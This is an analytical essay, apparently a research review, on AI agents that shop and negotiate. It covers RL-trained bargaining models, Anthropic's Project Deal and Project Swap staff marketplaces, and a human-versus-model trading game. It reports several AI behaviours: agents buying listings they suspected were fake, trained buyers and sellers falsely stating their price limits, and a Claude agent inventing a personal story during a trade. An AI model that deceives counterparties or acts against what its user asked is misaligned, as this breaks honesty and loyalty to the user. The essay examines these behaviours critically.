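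The agents wrote 315 times that a deal looked suspicious, and in 137 of those cases (43%) they bought the fake anyway. These counts are minimums, because some of the models don't reveal their reasoning. Claude Sonnet considered whether one very cheap air fryer was a trap, but decided that "nothing in the data points to that" and bought it.

Agents could easily have settled a doubt by asking the user, but across those 315 cases they asked a question only ten times, always about slipper sizes. This is the most direct evidence that agents had a relevant warning and did not act on it, although the warning concerned the seller's honesty and not the total cost.

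Claude Opus never bought the fake in 360 trips, while Gemini 4 Argon bought it 16% of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol 22% and Claude Haiku 60%. Each company's top model bought it least often. Agents also bought the fake more often when it was first in the list (65% of trips) than when it was anywhere else (34%).

One of the other listings differed only in offering a full refund, and agents chose it for 4% of purchases on the shelves without a fake. This is weak evidence that agents give returns a low priority, because the same shelf also offered a higher rating and a lower price.

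The test deserves only modest weight. One person designed and ran it, with six products and invented shops, and tested the models directly instead of the companies' shopping apps, which may have their own checks. The thousands of trips also reused the same few shelves, so they provide much less evidence than thousands of independent tests would. Every request and answer has been published, so other researchers can check the counts and rerun the trips with less obvious fakes.

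## Training negotiators to pay as little as possible

General-purpose models often overpay even when their instructions ask for the lowest price. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, published in April, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this by training a model to bargain harder. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, each attempt is given a score called a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A program calculated the reward from the agreed price, so no person had to judge whether a deal was good. In July, mostly the same group published a matching study of sellers.

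### A reward for every dollar off

The buyer was Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, and the seller was an untrained copy of it. They bargained over Amazon products, 802 for training and 128 held out for testing. Both saw the list price, but only the buyer was given its budget and only the seller was given its cost. The buyer could send at most six messages.

With B as the budget, C as the seller's cost and P as the agreed price, the reward for a deal was:

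reward = (B − P) / |B − C|

If the budget is above the seller's cost, the reward is the buyer's share of the surplus, from 0 if the buyer pays the full budget to 1 if it pays the seller's cost. If the budget is below the cost, any deal exceeds the budget and the reward is negative, but never below −1. Talks that ended without a deal scored 0. An offer above the budget, or a message in the wrong format, ended the negotiation with a score of −1. The program also stopped the seller from selling at a loss, so the buyer couldn't win by confusing the seller.

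At each training step, the buyer bargained eight times over each of 64 products, and the training favoured the attempts that scored better than the others for the same product. Sixty steps came to about 30,000 negotiations.

| On the test products | Before training | After training | GPT-5.4, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Negotiations ending in a deal | 73% | 92% | 92% |
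| Buyer's share of the surplus, when there was a deal | 24% | 84% | 44% |
| Negotiations with an offer above budget | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0% |

GPT-5.4 had no practice against this seller, so the comparison favours the trained model. Every buyer received the same instructions, which gave the goal as "to spend as little money as possible". Training therefore made the model much better at pursuing the goal it already had, rather than giving it a narrower one.

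The buyer lowered its opening bids quickly over the first 12 steps, until they were so low that sellers refused to deal. It then raised them a little, and after step 30 it lowered them again while still reaching a deal about 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues attribute this later success to better persuasion, but their experiment doesn't separate the effect of the wording from that of the bids. They could have tested this by replaying the same bids with neutral messages.

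### The same cologne at $56 and at $30

One test product was a bottle of men's cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24, which left a surplus of $32.76.

Before training, the buyer offered $50. The seller asked for $60, the buyer raised its offer to $56 and revealed that this was its maximum, and the seller accepted. Like the car buyers with large budgets, the buyer had treated its budget as the price to pay.

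After training, the buyer opened at $10. The seller replied that it couldn't go below $30. The buyer offered $25, and the seller suggested $35. The buyer then offered $30, saying it could pay no more, and the seller accepted.

| Price | What it represents | Buyer's reward | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $56.00 | Deal before training | 0 | $32.76 |
| $39.62 | Even split of the surplus | 0.50 | $16.38 |
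| $30.00 | Deal after training | 0.79 | $6.76 |
| $25.00 | The trained buyer's second offer | 0.95 | $1.76 |
| $23.24 | Seller's cost | 1 | $0 |

At $30, the buyer takes $26 of the surplus, or about 79%. Each dollar off the price adds about 0.03 to the reward, even when the price is already below the even split and the dollar is the last of the seller's profit. The formula also leaves out what the seller loses when talks fail. A buyer that was certain to get the even split would still score better on average by holding out for $30 if it had more than a 63% chance of getting that price.

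The transcript is less impressive as an example of persuasion. The buyer's instructions include a sample message that pleads a tight budget and offers $10 for an apple listed at $15. The trained buyer opened with almost the same words and the same $10, for a $70 cologne. The low bid may have influenced the seller more than the wording did. The first price the seller named was $30 after the $10 bid, compared with $60 after a $50 bid. The seller seems to have anchored on the buyer's bid, though one pair of negotiations can't establish that.

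### A seller trained to find the richest buyer

The July study, *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), trained a seller that also started as Qwen3-30B. It faced three buyers at once, all copies of the buyer from the April training. The buyers couldn't see one another's conversations. The seller could send seven messages in total and at most three to any one buyer, so it had to decide which buyers to pursue.

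One buyer's budget was 40% to 55% of the list price, another's was 65% to 80%, and the richest buyer's was 100% to 115%. The researchers hid each buyer's budget from the seller and fixed every opening bid at 25% to 30% of the list price so that the bids wouldn't reveal it.

With L as the list price, the reward for a sale was:

reward = (P − C) / (L − C), up to a maximum of 1

A sale at the list price or higher scored 1, failing to sell scored 0, and offering or agreeing to sell below cost scored −1.

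| On the test products | Before training | After 72 steps | GPT-5.1, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −0.15 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Negotiations ending in a sale | 36% | 83% | 68% |
| Share of the gap between cost and list price, when there was a sale | 5% | 70% | 18% |
| Sales that went to the richest buyer | 57% | 99.5% | 38% |
| Negotiations ended by a price below cost | 14.8% | 0% | 0% |

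The seller first learned not to sell at a loss, then to close more sales, and after about step 30 to hold out for a high price from the richest buyer. It did this by quoting the list price to several buyers and watching who raised their bid. Selling to whoever will pay most can be efficient, since that person may want the product most, but they may also just be richer.

A seller that holds out for a higher price loses some sales. In a harder test, the seller faced five buyers who chose their own opening bids. When the trained seller made a sale, it kept 77% of the gap between cost and list price, compared with 42% for GPT-5.1. But it sold the product only 71% of the time, compared with 95% for GPT-5.1. The trained seller still earned more on average. Its reward didn't include the loss to buyers who would have paid more than the seller's cost but didn't get the product.

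### "Fair" as a bargaining word

The July transcripts include a negotiation over a stroller caddy, a storage bag that straps to a stroller. The caddy cost the seller $18.75 and had a list price of $34.99. The agents described six different prices as fair.

| Price | Who called it fair | Description | Seller's profit at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9.28 | Buyer 3 | a fair deal | −$9.47 |
| $9.95 | Buyer 1 | fair and within budget | −$8.80 |
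| $10.45 | Buyer 2 | fair and low | −$8.30 |
| $18.00 | Buyer 2 | fair for both sides | −$0.75 |
| $32.50 | Buyer 2 | a fair compromise | $13.75 |
| $34.99 | The seller | fair market value | $16.24 |

The three lowest prices were the opening bids the researchers had assigned, so the buyers hadn't judged them fair before offering them. Buyer 2 didn't know the seller's cost, so it couldn't tell whether $18 was fair to both sides. The seller would have lost money at that price.

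The seller's phrase is easier to justify, because many people judge fairness by the posted price. But the seller also falsely called $34.99 its minimum, and soon afterwards it sold the caddy to Buyer 2 for $32.50. Buyer 2's budget was $38.37, so a price of $28.56 would have split the surplus evenly. At $32.50, the seller got 70% of it.

The trained buyer in the April transcript used "fair" in the same way. It called $25 a fair price for the cologne, which would have left the seller with 5% of the surplus. It also falsely claimed that it could go no higher than $30, when it had another $26.

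These rewards give a model no reason to use "fair" accurately. Training can reinforce the word if it helps to move the price, and a false claim doesn't lower the reward unless it ruins the deal. But a few transcripts can't show whether training made such claims more common. Models without this training also appeal to fairness in public while reasoning in private about their own interests, as in the supply-contract negotiations.

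Like a high opening price, a false minimum can mislead a buyer that wants an even split. If Buyer 2 had believed the seller and offered the midpoint between $34.99 and its own budget, it would have offered $36.68, giving the seller 91% of the real surplus.

### What a loyal agent owes its user

Liu and colleagues present the trained buyer as an improvement. They also tested it against a seller told to plead desperately for a better price, and suggest that other models did worse because of "artificial empathy". But GPT-5.4's share of the surplus only fell from 44% with the ordinary seller to 42% with the desperate one, so empathy explains little of its result. The trained buyer kept pressing for a lower price, and its deal rate dropped from 92% to 77%.

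Whether this is a fault depends on what a buyer agent owes its user, and whether it owes the seller anything.

The law on human agents offers a strong argument for seeking the lowest price. An agent owes a duty of loyalty to the principal, the person they act for. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) interpret loyalty as putting the principal's benefit above all else, within the law. They imagine a user who wants a phonograph for under $500. Two sellers offer identical ones, and the AI agent picks the more expensive because its seller has promised to help end animal cruelty, which fits the values the agent learned in training. A human agent who did this would fall short of the duty of loyalty, because the user pays extra for the agent's choice of values. An agent that paid $39.62 for the cologne out of kindness to the seller would be open to the same objection.

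Users may also need a tough negotiator. Many firms profit from customers' mistakes, such as choosing a phone contract that doesn't suit how much they call. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic analysis of markets run by AI agents, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect capable buyer agents to make such profits harder to earn. They also point out that an agent can keep bargaining long after a person would have run out of patience. Sellers can always refuse an offer, and the cologne seller could have turned down the sale on which it made $6.76.

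A loyal agent still has to work out what its user's interests are. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, a user wants a document delivered by 10 a.m. and will pay up to $100. One courier charges $95 and the postal service charges $75. They think it would probably be reasonable for the agent to choose the courier, given recent problems with the mail. If the user in the phonograph example had asked to support sellers that oppose animal cruelty, buying the cheaper phonograph would have been disloyal.

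Other work on loyalty also allows an agent to consider more than the lowest price. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* describes a loyal agent as one that puts its user's interests above those of the other parties to a deal. Greenwood's *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* gives the example of a man who asks for the best dishwasher for his needs and budget, which is broader than asking for the cheapest.

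In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) propose a legal duty of loyalty for companies that develop and deploy AI agents, which they say would require new legislation. They are concerned about hidden conflicts of interest, such as an AI travel agent booking an expensive hotel because its operator has a commercial tie to the hotel. An agent that pays a seller a little more because its user wants to be fair does not create such a conflict.

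It matters, then, whether users want agents to pay as little as possible. In The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, the law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher argue that people express values and relationships through shopping, for example by choosing fair-trade goods, joining boycotts or picking gifts. They want every shopping agent to have an off switch for such purchases. Their examples mostly concern what people buy and from whom, so they are only indirect evidence of how hard people want an agent to haggle. A user's request for a fair price is much more direct evidence, and an agent that responds by opening at $10 has ignored it.

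Riedl and Desai stress that agency law also protects third parties, such as the seller. The protections they describe concern whom the agent represents and whether the deal is binding, but don't entitle the seller to a good price.

### Goodwill and lost trades

Repeat business gives even a purely self-interested buyer a reason not to push for the lowest possible price. For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963), the law professor Stewart Macaulay interviewed businesspeople and lawyers in Wisconsin and found that firms often settled disputes without relying on the contract or threatening to sue, partly because they wanted to keep doing business with each other. A buyer who has a supplier's goodwill may get help that the contract doesn't guarantee.

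Both training programs leave this out, because each negotiation ends with the deal and has no effect on later ones. In the printer example, an agent that pushes shop C from $210 down to $172 saves the user $38. Suppose the shop might later do an urgent repair worth $100 more to the user than its price. If the hard bargaining lowers the chance of that repair by more than 38 percentage points, the user loses overall. A reward based only on the printer's price would still be higher for the $172 deal.

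But Macaulay studied companies that dealt with each other repeatedly, and a person buying cologne from a large retailer probably has no relationship to damage. He was also writing about how firms handle contracts and disputes, and two firms can bargain hard over price and still be flexible when a delivery goes wrong. His findings are a reason to consider goodwill where it exists, but they don't show that low offers usually destroy it.

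Price-only agents could also harm markets more widely. Lowering the price of the cologne from $39.62 to $30 moves $9.62 from the seller to the buyer without creating any value. Shahidi and colleagues warn that agents could end up only redistributing money in this way. They also expect some firms to respond to capable buyers by making their prices harder to understand. In hiring, they describe how low-effort automated applications can overwhelm employers. Sellers could have a similar problem if every buyer's agent sent $10 bids to dozens of shops.

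The April results contain more direct evidence of waste. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained buyer reached a deal in 75% of negotiations, compared with 91% when GPT-5.4 was also the buyer. The trained buyer got a reported 41% of the surplus, against GPT-5.4's 18%. But a failed negotiation leaves both sides with nothing, so if every product's surplus counts equally, the sellers lost more than the buyers gained.

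Competition may limit the damage from price-only agents. A shop that gets too many low bids can post a fixed price, and a buyer that loses too many deals can learn to concede sooner, as the trained buyer did after step 20. Pushing prices down also benefits customers when sellers have been charging far above cost. Hard bargaining is therefore not necessarily harmful overall, and neither training study measures its effect on a whole market.

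The claim that sellers can look after themselves is less convincing, because how well they do depends on which model represents them. The trained buyer got an 84% share against an untrained copy of itself, but a much smaller share against GPT-5.4. A small shop with a weak agent could do badly against customers with trained agents, and so could a customer with a weak agent against a trained seller.

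Training on price alone is easiest to defend when the user has asked for the lowest price on a particular product and doesn't expect to deal with the seller again. It's harder to defend for an agent that will handle every kind of request, because the model may keep bargaining the same way even when a user asks for something else. Researchers could include people's preferences beyond price in the reward, as AgoraBench partly does in its scoring. A simpler experiment would be to tell the trained buyer the seller's cost, ask it for a price fair to both sides, and see whether it still opens at $10.

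## Fairness and goodwill in Anthropic's staff marketplace

Unlike the cologne buyer, someone who buys a used bicycle from a colleague usually has reason to care what the seller thinks of them, because the two will meet again at work. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market among colleagues. For one week in December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of staff at the company's San Francisco office. The staff then rated the deals and exchanged the goods.

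### Four copies of one market

Sixty-nine employees volunteered. Each had a $100 budget, which Anthropic paid afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what the person's agent had bought and sold. Before trading began, Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each person's answers became their agent's instructions.

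The agents traded on Slack, a workplace chat service. A program repeatedly picked one at random, and that agent could post an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents bargained in ordinary language and never consulted the people they represented.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel with the same people and instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 was the company's strongest model at the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was its smallest.

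| Run | Agents | Staff could watch on Slack | Goods changed hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | all Opus | yes | yes |
| B | Opus or Haiku, at random | yes | no |
| C | Opus or Haiku, at random | no | no |
| D | all Opus | no | no |

Participants didn't learn which run counted until they had completed a survey about all four runs. In run A, the agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total. Across the four runs, the agents made 782 deals, with a median price of $12 and a mean of $20.05.

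### Different prices for the same goods

The same goods were on sale in every run, so Anthropic could compare an item's sale price with different agents. It used the 161 items that sold at least twice. An item sold for $2.68 more on average when Opus represented the seller and $2.45 less when Opus represented the buyer.

Each of these amounts is about a fifth of the median price. That comparison slightly overstates the effects, because a few expensive items can greatly shift an average in dollars. Relative to the mean price, the effects are about 13% and 12%.

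A simpler comparison used 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed run and Haiku sold in the other. Opus got $3.64 more per item on average. One of the article's examples is a lab-grown ruby, which Opus sold for $65 and Haiku for $35. Opus had asked for $60 and several interested buyers bid the price up, while Haiku had asked for $40 and a buyer talked it down. If the ruby is among the 44 items, it accounts for almost a fifth of the total difference.

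Anthropic acknowledges that some of the advantage may come from finding better trading partners rather than from bargaining. Opus agents also made about two more deals per person.

A blog post by dgallitelli, which summarises the study's technical appendix, gives the average price for each pairing of agents in the mixed runs.

| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Average price | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|
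| Opus | Opus | $18.63 | 115 |
| Opus | Haiku | $24.18 | 93 |
| Haiku | Opus | $18.84 | 104 |
| Haiku | Haiku | $19.69 | 52 |

Opus sellers got $5.55 more from Haiku buyers than from Opus buyers, but the two groups of buyers didn't buy the same things. When Anthropic accounted for this difference, having a Haiku buyer raised the price by less than half that amount. Judging by the counts, run D produced 232 deals, a quarter more than run A, although both runs had the same agents and instructions. Chance evidently had a large influence on who traded with whom, unless it mattered that staff could watch run A.

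A folding bike in need of repair sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku was the seller's agent and for $65 when Opus was. In the $65 sale, Opus was also the buyer's agent, and it announced in its first post that it could spend up to $100. The seller's agent asked for about $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and the seller's agent suggested splitting the difference. The buyer's agent accepted and called the price a fair bargain.

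As in the camera negotiations, $65 is only the midpoint between two offers. It also splits the surplus evenly if the owner would have taken as little as $30 and the buyer would have paid up to $100. But every participant had $100 for the whole market, so the $100 was probably the buyer's total budget, not what a broken bike was worth to them. If the bike was worth $70 to the buyer, an even split would have been $50.

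Announcing the $100 was risky. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested negotiating agents against a program that offers exactly the user's limit once it learns it. A simple rule-following agent captured 70% of the available surplus on average. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit to the agent's messages, it captured none. The bike's seller didn't exploit the disclosure that fully, and Liu notes that language models often fail to exploit a limit they have learned.

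### What an average of 4 can show

Survey participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning fair to both. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. dgallitelli gives the appendix's figures as 4.053 and 4.045, which reverses the order, but the difference is negligible either way.

The average would be 4 if every deal were fair, but also if half the deals cheated the buyer and half cheated the seller.

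| Ten deals | Ratings | Average rating | Average distance from 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fair | ten 4s | 4 | 0 |
| All slightly unfair | five 3s and five 5s | 4 | 1 |
| All very unfair | five 1s and five 7s | 4 | 3 |

Readers can tell the three markets apart from the last column but not from the average rating. Anthropic's article gives the averages without the spread. It describes the scores as hovering around 4, which suggests that most individual ratings were near the middle, but it could also mean only that the averages were near 4.

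Cancelling is an even bigger problem for the comparison between Opus and Haiku. The article doesn't specify which party each end of the scale stood for. Suppose 1 meant unfair to the seller and 7 meant unfair to the buyer. Someone whose agent sold a lamp too cheaply and overpaid for a chair might rate the deals 2 and 6. Their average would be 4, even though they had noticed both bad deals. If 1 meant unfair to the person answering, both ratings would be low and wouldn't cancel. Separate averages for purchases and sales would avoid the problem whichever way the scale ran.

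A single rating of 4 is also hard to interpret. A buyer can compare the price with what the item is worth to them, but usually doesn't know the lowest price the seller would have accepted. Someone who values a lamp at $20 and buys it for $16 may call that fair, even if the seller would have accepted $4 and therefore received three-quarters of the surplus. Someone who hardly cares about a $12 item may choose the middle of the scale just to finish the survey.

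Participants also rated the deals before exchanging any goods, so a buyer who later found that their lamp was scratched might have changed their mind about the deal.

Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* goes further and reports that they had no idea they were losing out. The satisfaction ratings leave more room for doubt. People rated their satisfaction with a deal 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale when their agent was Opus. If the model had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 38% of the time, but the data are also compatible with a real difference of up to about 0.7 points.

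Participants also ranked what they had bought and sold in each run. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, and 17 preferred the Opus run. With so few people, a split would have to be at least 20 to 8 to be statistically significant, so the result is consistent with either nobody or a modest majority noticing a difference.

The losses were easy to miss because they came to only about $2.50 a deal. Someone who made five deals would have lost about $13, spread over several small items.

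### "Not a haggler"

One participant, Mark, said in his interview that he would be trading with coworkers. He wanted to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler" and to help other people take up hobbies. Another, Brian, told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first" when buying. According to dgallitelli, about 41% of participants asked for aggressive bargaining.

Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and sort participants by whether they had asked for this. The table compares those who had with everyone else. The approximate 95% ranges follow from the p-values that Anthropic and dgallitelli report.

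| Outcome | Effect of asking for aggressive bargaining | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sells | +5 percentage points | −8 to +18 |
| Price received as a seller | +$6.04 | $0 to +$12 |
| Price paid as a buyer | +$0.56 | −$3.30 to +$4.50 |

The $6 looks like a reward for toughness, but aggressive sellers had also set their asking prices about $26 higher in the interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for asking prices, the effect shrank to $0.95 and was no longer close to significant. (The footnote with this figure describes a calculation about the share of the gap between a seller's asking price and minimum price, so it's unclear why the answer is in dollars.)

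Accounting for asking prices is the right way to test whether an agent bargained harder because its user told it to. It is less suitable for testing whether toughness pays, because setting a high asking price is part of tough selling. Aggressive sellers may also have owned more valuable things.

The result for buyers is too imprecise to support a strong conclusion. The range includes a saving of $3.30, more than the $2.45 that buyers saved by having Opus. Anthropic is right that the model had a detectable effect on prices and the instruction did not, but for buyers the instruction might have mattered as much as the model. Anthropic also assigned the models at random, while participants chose their own instructions. The comparison for buyers didn't hold the item constant, so if people who wanted hard bargaining also wanted more expensive items, the higher prices could have hidden a real saving.

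None of this tests whether Mark's agent followed his request, because the comparison group contained everyone who hadn't asked for aggression, including people who wanted to seem kind and people who had no opinion. The agent could have followed his request in its tone, in its prices or not at all.

Tone seems the most likely of these. A participant called Rowan asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent did so throughout its listings and negotiations, including the one for the bike. An agent that can follow instructions about tone this closely can presumably also be polite.

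Price is harder to guess. Suppose a colleague of Mark's lists a chair for $15. A buyer who doesn't want to seem like a haggler might pay the $15. Mark's agent could instead praise the chair, thank the colleague warmly and bargain the price down to $11. The colleague would get $4 less than the asking price and might reasonably think that Mark had haggled.

Researchers could answer much of this from the negotiation records. They could count the counteroffers from agents with friendly instructions and check how far those agents pushed sellers below their asking prices. People who hadn't seen the instructions could rate the messages for warmth. Researchers could also ask Mark's colleagues what they thought of him afterwards, because the survey results Anthropic reports are about the deals and the service.

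A few exchanges involved goodwill. In one, an employee's agent offered a free day with the employee's dog, and another employee's agent accepted after a long discussion. The employees and the dog met as arranged. During the discussion, one agent made up a story about having just moved into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. Even a harmless invention like this can embarrass a user if a colleague asks about it.

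### Ruthless and considerate book traders

In a later experiment, *Project Swap* (September 2026), Anthropic assigned the agents' instructions itself. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. Each chatted with Claude about what they liked to read, and an agent then traded on their behalf. Anthropic also repeated the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions.

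The experiment had 201 participants, according to Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*. Half the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half also had to make sure everyone went home with a book. The considerate agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. The instruction therefore affected both how the agents talked and what they agreed to.

On a scale from 0 to 1, ruthless agents did only 0.02 better for their users than considerate ones, while Opus agents did 0.12 better than Haiku agents. Anthropic's summary presents this as evidence that the model matters more than the instructions. The small gap between ruthless and considerate agents is also encouraging for someone like Mark, because it suggests that an agent can be considerate without giving up much.

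Clubic reports, however, that the scores are based on Claude's ranking of the books, and an agent's ranking agreed with its user's on only 61% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. By their own ranking, a user might have lost more or less than 0.02. Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about their users, and less because of how the agents traded. In a similar case in Project Deal, an agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

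The book traders also had an easier instruction than Mark's agent did. Whether everyone has a book is something an agent can check. Whether colleagues think of Mark as nice is much vaguer, and no price tells the agent that it has succeeded.

Tests of loyalty to the user can leave out a user's wish to be kind to the other side. Liu's benchmark checks, among other things, whether an agent stays within its user's limits, keeps secrets and asks for permission when it should. Across 17 open-weight models, 48% of agreements broke at least one of the duties it tests. None of the checks covers a wish to be kind, so an agent could pass them all and still irritate everyone it dealt with.

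Anthropic seems to be considering the problem. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company has been asking law firms how lawyers pursue a client's interests while keeping the outcome reasonable. One idea was for users to sign a document stating the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Mark could have included his request in such a document, but the agent would still have had to work out what it meant for the price of a chair.

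### Small stakes among colleagues

The participants in Project Deal worked for the company that makes Claude and had volunteered to let it trade for them, so they were probably more forgiving than most customers would be. Eight of the 69 never started the survey, and another nine didn't finish it. If the people who dropped out were less happy with their deals, the survey results are too favourable. dgallitelli adds that Anthropic did not register its analysis in advance and has not released the data.

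The stakes were also low. Most of the goods were things people wanted to clear out, and the $100 was a gift. Someone who sells an unwanted lamp for $8 instead of $12 may not mind, but the same percentage off a salary or a car would matter a great deal. Mark's generosity towards his colleagues' hobbies cost him little at these prices, and people might give very different instructions when more money is involved.

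The benefits of goodwill usually come later, and the experiment ended too soon to measure them. The agents had no second market in which a colleague could refuse to deal with someone who had lowballed them. The employees kept working together, but they completed the survey before they met to exchange the goods, so their ratings could not reflect any resentment over hard bargaining that developed at the handover or in the following weeks.

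A simulated market could cover a longer period. In *BazaarBench* (2026), agents buy and sell second-hand goods and rate each other after each deal. Researchers could give half the agents Mark's instruction and half Brian's, and let sellers see a buyer's past ratings. This would test whether a reputation for haggling costs a buyer more than the haggling saves.

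## How people bargain and judge deals, compared with models

In Project Deal, Anthropic's staff judged deals that Claude had made for them but did none of the bargaining, so the project can't show whether people would have bargained differently. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and models traded in the same trading game, as well as how much they earned.

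### Trading coloured chips

Three players each start with ten chips in each of two, three or four colours. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. Each player has a private value for every other colour, which the program picks at random between 10 cents and $1. Players gain by moving chips to whoever values them most. Suppose Ann values a blue chip at 20 cents and Ben at 90 cents. If Ann gives Ben a blue chip for a green one, she gains 30 cents and he gains 40.

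Each player makes three proposals, offering some chips of one colour for some of another. The other two accept or decline at the same time, and if both accept, the program picks one of them at random. Players can see one another's chips and past trades but not their values. They can't talk, so the only way to persuade someone is to make a better offer.

The researchers recruited 216 people in the United States, who played in groups of three for real money. They then replayed the same 144 games, with the same starting values, using groups of GPT-4o, groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro and groups of Bayesian agents. Each group had only one kind of player. The Bayesian agent, a program written for this game, lists the values the other players might have, removes those that conflict with their answers, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

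The table shows each group's total gain as a share of the most that its three players could have gained together.

| Players | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |

The differences between people and GPT-4o are small enough to be due to chance, but their proposals were very different. These are the averages for the game with three colours.

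| Proposer | Chips given per chip requested, accepted proposals | Proposer's gain from them | Chips given per chip requested, other proposals | Proposer's gain had they gone through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.04 | $1.21 | 0.84 | $1.83 |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | $0.44 | 0.92 | $0.35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.39 | $0.33 | 1.08 | $0.53 |
| Bayesian agents | 0.94 | $3.17 | 0.78 | $3.39 |

People mostly proposed swapping about equal numbers of chips. GPT-4o often offered more chips than it asked for, and it earned about a third as much from its accepted proposals as people did from theirs. Groups of GPT-4o players still matched people's total gain because the rest went to the players who accepted the offers. Among copies of the same model, this evens out because each player also receives generous offers from the others. A GPT-4o agent trading with Bayesian agents might give much more than it got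 back.

### Fairness or closing the deal

Qian and colleagues interpret people's equal swaps as a sign of fairness norms, but swapping equal numbers of chips doesn't mean gaining equally. Suppose Ann values a blue chip at 45 cents, Ben values it at $1, and both value a green chip at 50 cents. If Ann trades Ben one blue chip for one green, she gains 5 cents and he gains 50. To split the gain evenly, Ben would have to pay 1.45 green chips for each blue one. Neither player can work this out without knowing the other's value, so people may have counted chips as an easier standard of fairness.

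Equal swaps can also be self-interested. When someone offers a green chip for a blue one, there is about a 69% chance that at least one of two strangers will gain from accepting. When players described their strategies, 112 answers mentioned maximising profit and 56 mentioned collaboration. Two smaller models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, proposed one-for-one swaps about 90% of the time. The researchers attributed this to the limited range of trades such models come up with. A one-for-one ratio alone is weak evidence that a trader wants to be fair.

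GPT-4o's concessions are even harder to describe as fairness. Its instructions were to make as much money as possible and never to propose a trade that lost money. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the same instructions, but it lost an average of about 30 cents on each of its accepted proposals in the two-colour game. A trader doesn't have to take a loss so that the other side can gain under any of the usual accounts of a fair price.

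Qian and colleagues suggest that training on cooperative conversations teaches models to avoid friction, and that a generous offer is a quick way to get agreement. Poor arithmetic may also have contributed. People could see on their screen what their chips would be worth after a proposed trade, while the models had to calculate this themselves when proposing.

Economists separate generosity from fear of refusal by taking away the other player's right to refuse, as in the dictator game. Researchers could run the same test on the models and show them the value of each proposal. A model that still gave extra chips would not be doing it to win acceptance. If it stopped, it had probably been giving them to close the deal.

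Both models date from 2024, and later comparisons have had mixed results. *LLM Rationalis?* found that people adapted to the situation, while four leading models stayed near the extremes of the range in which a deal was possible, regardless of who had more leverage. It found no improvement with better models. But *PieArena: Language Agents Negotiating Against Yale MBAs* describes agents that outperform trained business students, so the trading game is a poor guide to how much current agents can earn.

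### MERIT: a score fitted to people's choices

The trading game measures success in money. AgoraBench, the source of the camera test, uses a score called MERIT, which Oh and colleagues fitted to people's choices. It has three parts:

consumer surplus = (budget − price) / (budget − seller's cost)

negotiation power = (opening price − price) / (opening price − seller's cost)

acquisition ratio = similarity between the item bought and the item wanted

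The "budget" here is the buyer's reservation price, and the opening price is the seller's. To compute the acquisition ratio, a language model turns the item the buyer wanted and the item it got into two long lists of numbers. The ratio is the cosine of the angle between them, and it equals 1 if the buyer gets exactly what it wanted. For a buyer who wants a DSLR (a camera with interchangeable lenses), an ordinary digital camera scores 0.78 and a film camera 0.57.

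The full score is:

MERIT = 1.01 × consumer surplus + 0.88 × negotiation power + 1.10 × acquisition ratio

The table applies it to the earlier single-camera example, with a cost of $400, a budget of $500 and an opening price of $550.

| Price | Consumer surplus | Negotiation power | MERIT | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.40 | $100 |
| $450 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 2.20 | $50 |
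| $410 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 2.84 | $10 |
| $400 | 1 | 1 | 3.00 | $0 |
| No deal | – | – | 0 | $0 |

With only one item for sale, the acquisition ratio is always 1, so among completed deals only the price changes the score. A buyer scores highest by leaving the seller with nothing. The score also rewards closing a deal even when the buyer gains nothing from it. Paying $500 for a camera worth exactly $500 to the buyer scores 1.40 instead of 0.

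### What 180 people chose

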